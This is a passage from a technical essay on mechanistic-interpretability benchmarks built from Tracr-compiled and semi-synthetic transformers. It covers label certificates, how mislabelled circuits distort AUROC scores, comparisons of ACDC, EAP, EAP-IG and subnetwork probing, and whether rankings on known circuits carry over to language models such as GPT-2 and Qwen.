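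For the running-sum program from issue 11, the certificate fails before the checker checks any weights. The checker first computes which values can occur in `means`, the running average that the program then multiplies by the number of tokens. Inputs of up to five tokens can produce 21 different values, but the label provides dimensions for only 1, 2 and 3. The encoding $e_v$ is undefined for the other 18, so the checker has no correct vector to compare with.

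Restricting the check to inputs whose average is a whole number doesn't rescue the program. On the input 1, 3 the average at the second position is 2, which has a dimension:

| | Dimension for 1 | Dimension for 2 | Dimension for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct encoding of 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What the attention head writes | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Error | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The largest error is 1. The lookup table for the multiplication reads this vector together with a five-valued variable, and the bound for such tables requires errors below 1/14. The check fails at the attention head that computes `means`, one layer before the multiplication.

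An output test of the same program shows only a wrong number, and someone then has to trace the error back through the layers. The failed certificate identifies the variable and the head. Unlike the result of Tracr's own validator, it doesn't depend on choosing an input that happens to expose the error.

### Two faults that fail later, or only inside

The program with two aggregates in a row, from langosco's issue 25, fails at a different point. Its label must specify how the network represents `None`. The natural choice is a vector of zeros, which the attention heads produce almost exactly. With this encoding, both heads pass the check and only the decoder fails, because it never returns `None`.

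So the network's internal encoding of `None` is correct, and correcting the decoder would repair this program. To catch longer programs in which a later block merges `None` with 0, the validator should also require that different values of a variable have encodings more than $2\varepsilon_v$ apart.

Counting shows how a variable can go wrong before the output does. Assume that the count is stored as a one-hot vector, and that each step of Tracr's staircase has its boundary midway between neighbouring values. At the default slope of 100, part of a count $w$ then leaks into the dimension for $w-1$. If the expression is positive, the leak is

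$$1 - \frac{50}{w(w+1)}.$$

| True count | Entry for the true count | Entry for one less | Decoded count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 9 |

A program that outputs the count gives the right answer up to 9, so output tests with shorter inputs would find no fault, but a certificate that allows an error of 0.01 fails at 7. The difference matters to a benchmark because a method that examines activations would find a blend of two values where the label specifies a one-hot vector. The error can also affect later layers. A head that uses a count of 9 as its key would get a score of 56 instead of 100 and lose about 0.4% of its weight to the start token.

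### Labels need a stricter check than compilers do

Users of an ordinary compiler don't care what happens to intermediate variables, so the usual definitions of correctness leave them out. Leroy's definition covers a program's inputs and outputs and whether it terminates, and Necula's covers function calls and returns. The simulation relation is only a means of proving that the source and compiled programs agree on these, and users never need to see it. In interpretability, the relation is the valuable part, and a benchmark could publish it as the label, because it gives the location, encoding and maximum error of each variable on every input.

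But a relation of the usual kind doesn't fully establish mechanism agreement. In the altered `frac_prevs` network that bypasses `is_x`, both variables have the right values after every layer, so the relation holds and the validator accepts the network. That is right for a compiler, because reading the same value from a more convenient place is a standard optimisation, but wrong for a benchmark, because the network is labelled as computing `frac_prevs` from `is_x`.

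One remedy is to check each block as if its inputs were independent. The checker would set `is_x` to 1 at a position whose token is `a`, which never happens in a normal run, and require the average to change accordingly. The altered network would fail this check. Tracr's sparse weights also allow a simpler check, which requires a block's weights to be zero on all dimensions except those of the variables it should read, the variable it should write, the constant and the start marker.

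With this extra condition, the induction also covers interchange interventions. Swapping in a variable's value from another run only gives the next block a different permitted value, and the checker has shown that the block handles every permitted value correctly. For a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and inputs up to ten tokens long, the proof would cover about $10^{14}$ pairs of inputs without running any of them. Swaps can create combinations of values that never occur together in a normal run, so the checker has to include these combinations in its cases, and reject or exclude any for which the program's function is undefined.

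Without the condition on zero weights, a certificate doesn't cover components outside the label. For example, an unlabelled head could supply a constant part of a labelled variable, and the relation would still hold. Checking the condition would expose such a head in a Tracr model. It doesn't help with the trained networks in InterpBench, where few weights are likely to be exactly zero, so interventions remain the main evidence for those networks.

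A certificate also can't show that the program performs the intended task. That still takes an independent reference, like the Python functions in *TracrBench*.

### What users would still have to trust

A validator replaces trust in the compiler with trust in a shorter list of things:

- **The meaning of RASP.** The checker compares the weights with its own definition of each operation. If that definition treats `None` or the causal mask differently from the library in which someone wrote the program, the certificate is about a different program. The comparison should also start from the original source, because Tracr simplifies programs before it translates them.
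- **The checker.** A bug in it could let a bad model through. A proof in Lean, like the one for Axon's checker, would reduce this risk. Axon has no counterpart to softmax, however, so the effort could be quite different.
- **The label.** The checker confirms what the label states, even if that is less than a user expects. A label that leaves out a variable will pass without it, just as a weakened theorem passes in Lean.
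- **The software and hardware that run the network.** The check reasons about multiplication, addition and softmax as mathematical operations. It can allow for rounding in its tolerances, but not for a bug in XLA or a convention that nobody included in the model, as with register x18.
- **The conversion to another library.** Tracr produces weights for JAX, while many interpretability tools use PyTorch. The converted network also has to use the same activation function, leave out layer normalisation and scale its attention scores in the same way.

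The scaling of attention scores is easy to get wrong. In the transformer that Lindner and colleagues describe, each head divides its scores by the square root of its key size, and Tracr's weights must compensate. If a conversion applied the division a second time, a head with a key size of 100 would in effect multiply its scores by 10 instead of 100, and the start token would take a noticeable share of the attention weight. Running the validator on the JAX weights would not reveal this error. The benchmark's makers could write the PyTorch version of attention into the validator, run it on the converted weights, and then test the remaining code by comparing the two networks on a sample of inputs.

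## What a score on compiled models supports

No benchmark of compiled models appears to come with certificates of this kind, so some labels may be wrong. How much that affects a score depends on how many labels are wrong and on what the benchmark grades. Even with perfect labels, a score covers only networks built in one way, and most users want to know about networks that weren't built from a program.

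### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a tenth of the models in a benchmark have wrong labels, and the score is the share of models that a method explains as the label does. A perfect method describes every network as it really is. If its descriptions never match a wrong label, it scores at most 90%. In general, let $e$ be the share of mislabelled models, $a$ the method's success rate on the correctly labelled ones, and $w$ the rate at which it agrees with wrong labels. Its score is

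$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,w.$$

If no method ever matches a wrong label ($w = 0$), wrong labels lower every score by the same factor and don't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some methods match wrong labels more often than others. Suppose method A gives the right answer for 80% of networks and never matches a wrong label. Method B gives the right answer for only 75%, but it partly guesses which program a person would have written, so it also matches 75% of the wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, A scores 72% and B scores 75%. B scores higher than A whenever more than 6.25% of the labels are wrong.

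Methods trained on a benchmark's own labels are the most likely to behave like B. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* presents one such method, which trains a graph neural network on models with labelled circuits and then applies it to other models. If the same labelling error occurs in both groups of models, the method learns to reproduce it.

Tests of circuit discovery usually mark single connections, so a label can be partly wrong. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Take a network with 110 connections and a labelled circuit of ten:

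- If the label omits one connection that the network does use, a perfect method ranks eleven connections at the top in no particular order. Its AUROC is about 0.995.
- If the label includes one connection that the network doesn't use, a perfect method gives that connection a random place among the rest. Its AUROC is about 0.95.
- If the labelled circuit has only two connections and the network doesn't use one of them, the AUROC falls to about 0.75.

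Omitted connections therefore barely change the AUROC, while a superfluous connection lowers it considerably when the circuit is small. Small circuits are common in InterpBench. Some of the circuits in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* have three connections or fewer.

The same error can also recur across many models. The same study excluded 48 of InterpBench's 84 program-based models because each had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective. Many of the duplicates probably apply a single function, such as doubling, squaring or sine, to each number. An average over all 84 models gives these few circuits a lot of weight, and a mistake in the rule for labelling one of them would affect every copy.

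### Which tests would notice a fault

The running-sum fault from issue 11 might not affect a test of connections. According to the label, the attention head reads the tokens and positions, and the MLP reads the head's output and the positions. The faulty network uses all of these connections, so a method that finds them gets full marks, even though the network wrongly multiplies the most common token by the number of tokens. In a test of variable values, however, a correct reading of the network contradicts the label whenever the input contains two different tokens. In a test of recovered programs, the correct answer differs from the labelled program.

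Other faults have different effects:

| Fault | Connections | Variable values | Recovered program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum stored as a categorical variable | As labelled | Wrong unless all tokens are equal | Wrong |
| Count too high for Tracr's default setting | As labelled | Blends of two counts from 7 up | Wrong for large counts |
| `is_x` computed but bypassed (an invented case) | Wrong | As labelled | Wrong in one step |
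| Unlabelled head adds a constant (suspected in InterpBench) | Incomplete, by some definitions | Partly stored elsewhere | As labelled |

The compiler faults that users have reported therefore damage rankings of circuit-discovery methods the least, and such rankings are the main use of these benchmarks so far. Doubts about these rankings come mostly from how researchers score the methods and how they made the models.

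### ACDC and the first rankings

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al.) compares ACDC with two older methods. ACDC permanently removes a connection if substituting the activation from another input changes the network's predictions by less than a threshold. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to train a mask over the network's components, with a penalty for keeping many of them. The third method ranks attention heads by an importance score. Varying the threshold or the penalty produces circuits of many sizes, from which one can calculate an AUROC.

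The comparison covered two Tracr networks and three circuits that researchers had found by hand in language models. ACDC had the highest AUROC on three of the five, including one of the Tracr networks. Conmy and colleagues called it competitive with the gradient-based methods but not robust, because it failed in some settings. Gupta and colleagues interpreted the same results as showing that ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well. Five circuits could hardly have settled which method was better, since even if one had won on all five, a standard paired test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) would have given a p-value of 0.06.

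Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on InterpBench's 16 main models and added two methods. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) averages gradients at several points between two inputs. They also ran a version of subnetwork probing that masks connections instead of components. The effect size below is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's on a randomly chosen model.

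| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, by component | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The paper concludes that ACDC is significantly better than EAP and both versions of subnetwork probing, and statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. ACDC's lead over plain EAP is large, but its lead over subnetwork probing is less impressive than the p-values suggest. On the paper's scale, an effect size must reach 0.56 to count as small, and the effect size for probing by connection is slightly lower than the one for EAP-IG. The p-values also don't fit the unpaired test that the paper names, which would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541 with 16 models per method. They look like the results of a paired test. That is a sensible choice because every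 method ran on the same models, but it can make a small, consistent advantage statistically significant. Five methods allow ten comparisons, so a single p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence.

The result with p ≈ 0.0004 is for the version of probing that selects components, which the scoring put at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as selected whenever the components at both ends were selected. Two components can belong to a circuit that doesn't use the connection between them, so selecting both correctly still counts as an error on that connection. When probing selects connections directly, most of ACDC's lead disappears.

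### Flat gradients

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for the ranking. They found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until they scored 100% on the intervention tests. Subnetwork probing and EAP need gradients, while ACDC makes real substitutions instead.

A toy example shows how this can mislead EAP. Let a network's output depend on one activation $x$ as

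$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-1/2)}}.$$

The output is nearly 1 at $x=1$ and nearly 0 at $x=0$, so replacing a 1 with a 0 changes it by nearly 1. EAP estimates this effect by multiplying the change in $x$ by the slope at the original input. The slope at $x=1$ is only about 0.0009, so EAP estimates an effect of 0.0009 and ranks a decisive connection as negligible. Averaging the slope over ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 gives 1.00, which matches the actual effect. EAP-IG is based on this kind of averaging, which is consistent with the large gap between the two methods.

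Small gradients explain the results for subnetwork probing less well. Probing by connection also needs gradients and still performed nearly as well as ACDC, so small gradients are unlikely to be the main reason probing by component did badly.

If training to 100% flattened the gradients, then EAP's low rank partly reflects how these models were made. Results on other models also suggest this. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tested a different selection of 16 models, mostly from InterpBench, and found a median AUROC of 0.960 for EAP under one way of scoring, compared with 0.979 for ACDC. EAP's low rank still reveals a weakness, because an ordinary trained network can also be so confident on an input that its gradients are close to zero.

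### Rankings that depend on the scoring

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran all five methods and scored them in several ways. One of these needs no label. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the network prefers one answer over another and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone behaves like the whole network. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over circuits of all sizes:

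$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections. Lower is better. If a method's circuits behave like an empty network below $k = 0.05$ and like the full one above it, its CMD is 0.05.

| Method | Median AUROC, all thresholds | Mean average precision | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
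| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, by component | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

Average precision, like AUROC, compares a method's circuits with the label, but it depends more on the connections that the method ranks highest. EAP ranks third of the five methods by AUROC but last by CMD, while probing by connection rises from fourth to second. The models are the same in every column, so neither the compiler nor the training can explain these changes in rank. Probing by connection looks for subgraphs that reproduce a network's behaviour, and such subgraphs need not contain the labelled connections.

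The ranking of the methods also depends on which points make up the ROC curve. The first column uses every available threshold. The study's main evaluation uses ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and in that evaluation EAP-IG has the highest median and ACDC drops below both of the paper's new methods. For a network with 110 connections, the three smallest sizes allow less than one connection, so they add nothing to the curve. Using every threshold also has a drawback, because ACDC and subnetwork probing have at most 16 points each, while the other methods have one for every distinct score.

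A high AUROC also doesn't show that a method has found the whole circuit. The median circuit contains 5.7% of a network's connections, so a method can rank most irrelevant connections low and still put the wrong ones at the top of its list. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* limited each method to as many connections as the labelled circuit has, the best median precision was 71%, for ACDC, and no method's median recall exceeded 59%, even though the networks were very small.

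### How realistic the models are

Lindner and colleagues describe Tracr's models as "not necessarily realistic", though they note that training could in principle produce such weights. Most of the weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions (*superposition*). Neither Tracr's models nor InterpBench's have layer normalisation.

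Because of these differences, a researcher who tunes ACDC only on Tracr models might pick a setting that misleads on other networks. Conmy and colleagues found that, on the two Tracr networks, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from other inputs. In half of InterpBench's 16 main models, however, Gupta and colleagues found that zeroing made some unlabelled components look important, while using activations from other inputs showed little or no effect for such components.

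Gupta and colleagues designed InterpBench to reduce this problem, and they give two kinds of evidence that it does. They first compared the distributions of weights in networks for `frac_prevs`. The divergence from a naturally trained network was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for a semi-synthetic one. This is a large improvement, but only for one program, and a histogram doesn't show where the weights are, so shuffling a network's weights would destroy its computation without changing the histogram.

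The second comparison concerns behaviour. They ran ACDC at many thresholds on each kind of network, replaced every component that ACDC rejected with its average activation, and recorded the accuracy that remained. Over five programs, the resulting curves had these average correlations with those of naturally trained networks:

| Kind of network | Correlation with naturally trained networks |
|---|---|
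| Tracr | 0.57 |
| Semi-synthetic, trained with the strict loss | 0.80 |
| Semi-synthetic, trained without it | 0.86 |

Removing more of any network tends to lower its accuracy, so even unrelated networks should show some correlation. For this test, Gupta and colleagues also gave the semi-synthetic networks the same architecture as the Tracr models, without the spare attention heads of the released benchmark. In the last row, the networks trained without the strict loss resemble natural ones slightly more. This may indicate a trade-off between reliable labels and realism, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a substantial claim.

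The same paper's appendix includes a less favorable comparison on a task called *indirect object identification*, in which a model has to complete a sentence like "After Ann and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann". Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of single components both in GPT-2 small, a trained language model in which researchers had found a circuit by hand, and in InterpBench's model for the task.

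| | GPT-2 small | InterpBench's model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed by a component in the circuit | 2.8% on average | 99% for the median component |
| Outputs changed by a component outside it | 0.9% on average | at most 0.1% |

The figures for GPT-2 leave out the first MLP, which changes 99.9% of outputs although the hand-made circuit doesn't include it. In the semi-synthetic model, each component matters either almost always or almost never. In GPT-2, the effects are small and spread over many components, probably because several can do the same work. So although the weights of InterpBench's models look natural, the models don't divide work among their components the way GPT-2 does. A method could easily separate the circuit's components from the rest in the semi-synthetic model and still fail to do so in GPT-2.

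### The minimum-bar argument

Scores on unrealistic models may still be useful for ruling methods out, though a good score would prove little. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the right circuit in their models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models either. They call this a worst-case analysis, although the models are closer to an easy case because each is very small, performs a single task and has a known circuit with clear boundaries.

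The argument assumes that every difference between these models and trained ones makes the trained ones harder to interpret. This seems right for size, redundancy and superposition. The assumption fails if a method relies on something that only trained networks have. Sparse autoencoders, for example, try to separate features stored in superposition. Gupta and colleagues didn't test them, because their models have too few features for the results to mean much. A sparse autoencoder that did badly on InterpBench would have failed at a problem it wasn't designed for.

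Techniques that deal with noise may be another example. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to find circuits in language models, judged by faithfulness. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did discarding components whose contribution to the model's behaviour is unstable. A benchmark like InterpBench might show no benefit from discarding unstable components, because a component whose contribution is nearly all or nothing has little instability to filter out.

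A failure is more informative when someone has traced its cause. EAP has trouble with flat gradients because of its formula, so the problem can recur in any network that has them. When a method loses points for ignoring connections that carry only position information, whether those connections should count is a matter of definition. If the label is wrong, the error is in the benchmark.

### Known circuits beside trained language models

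The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) can be used to check whether rankings of methods on known circuits carry over to ordinary language models. Mueller and colleagues tested the same methods on four such models and on one semi-synthetic model, which they trained to follow a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. They wrote this circuit by hand, without Tracr, so compiler faults can't have affected it. They scored the methods by AUROC on the semi-synthetic model and by CMD on the other four, because those have no known circuit.

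The table gives results for indirect object identification. *Edge activation patching* makes a real substitution for each connection in turn, without removing connections step by step as ACDC does. *Uniform gradient sampling* trains a mask over connections. *Information flow routes* makes no interventions and looks for components whose output resembles a later component's input.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD, lower is better) |
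|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Edge activation patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit but best of all methods on GPT-2, so using the known circuit as a minimum bar would have excluded it. Information flow routes did about as well as one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit, but barely better than random on Qwen and worse than random on the two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. In this table, whether a method passed the bar didn't predict how well it did on the language models.

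There are reasons not to read too much into this comparison. Mueller and colleagues ran edge activation patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may have hurt its scores on some models more than others. The known-circuit results come from a single model, on which random scores averaged 0.44 over three runs instead of the expected 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths between methods probably mean nothing. The columns also measure different things, and the rerun on InterpBench shows that AUROC and CMD can rank the same methods differently on the same models.

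Nor do the trained models agree among themselves. Mueller and colleagues scored ten method variants on all three of these networks, and one can calculate from the scores how well the rankings match (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation):

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 small | −0.03 |
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.47 |

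With only ten variants, these numbers are rough, and edge activation patching alone accounts for much of the disagreement. Without it, the first correlation rises to about 0.35. Even so, the ranking on the network with the known circuit predicted the ranking on Qwen at least as well as the ranking on GPT-2 did. A ranking from any single network poorly predicts the ranking on another, whether or not the network was built around a known circuit.

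The result that holds up best is the strong performance of EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients. It matched ACDC on InterpBench's main models, came close to the top in the rerun, and had the best average results on MIB's language models. MIB doesn't include ACDC, so its results can't be used to check ACDC's lead over plain EAP on InterpBench.

Researchers can also use known programs to calibrate a measurement before applying it to trained networks. Sun and Toneva did this with congruity, their score for whether two networks share an interpretation. After testing it on networks built from six RASP programs, they applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them,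 which matches those findings. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason. The agreement is encouraging, but it is again agreement with circuits that people found without a known correct answer to check against.
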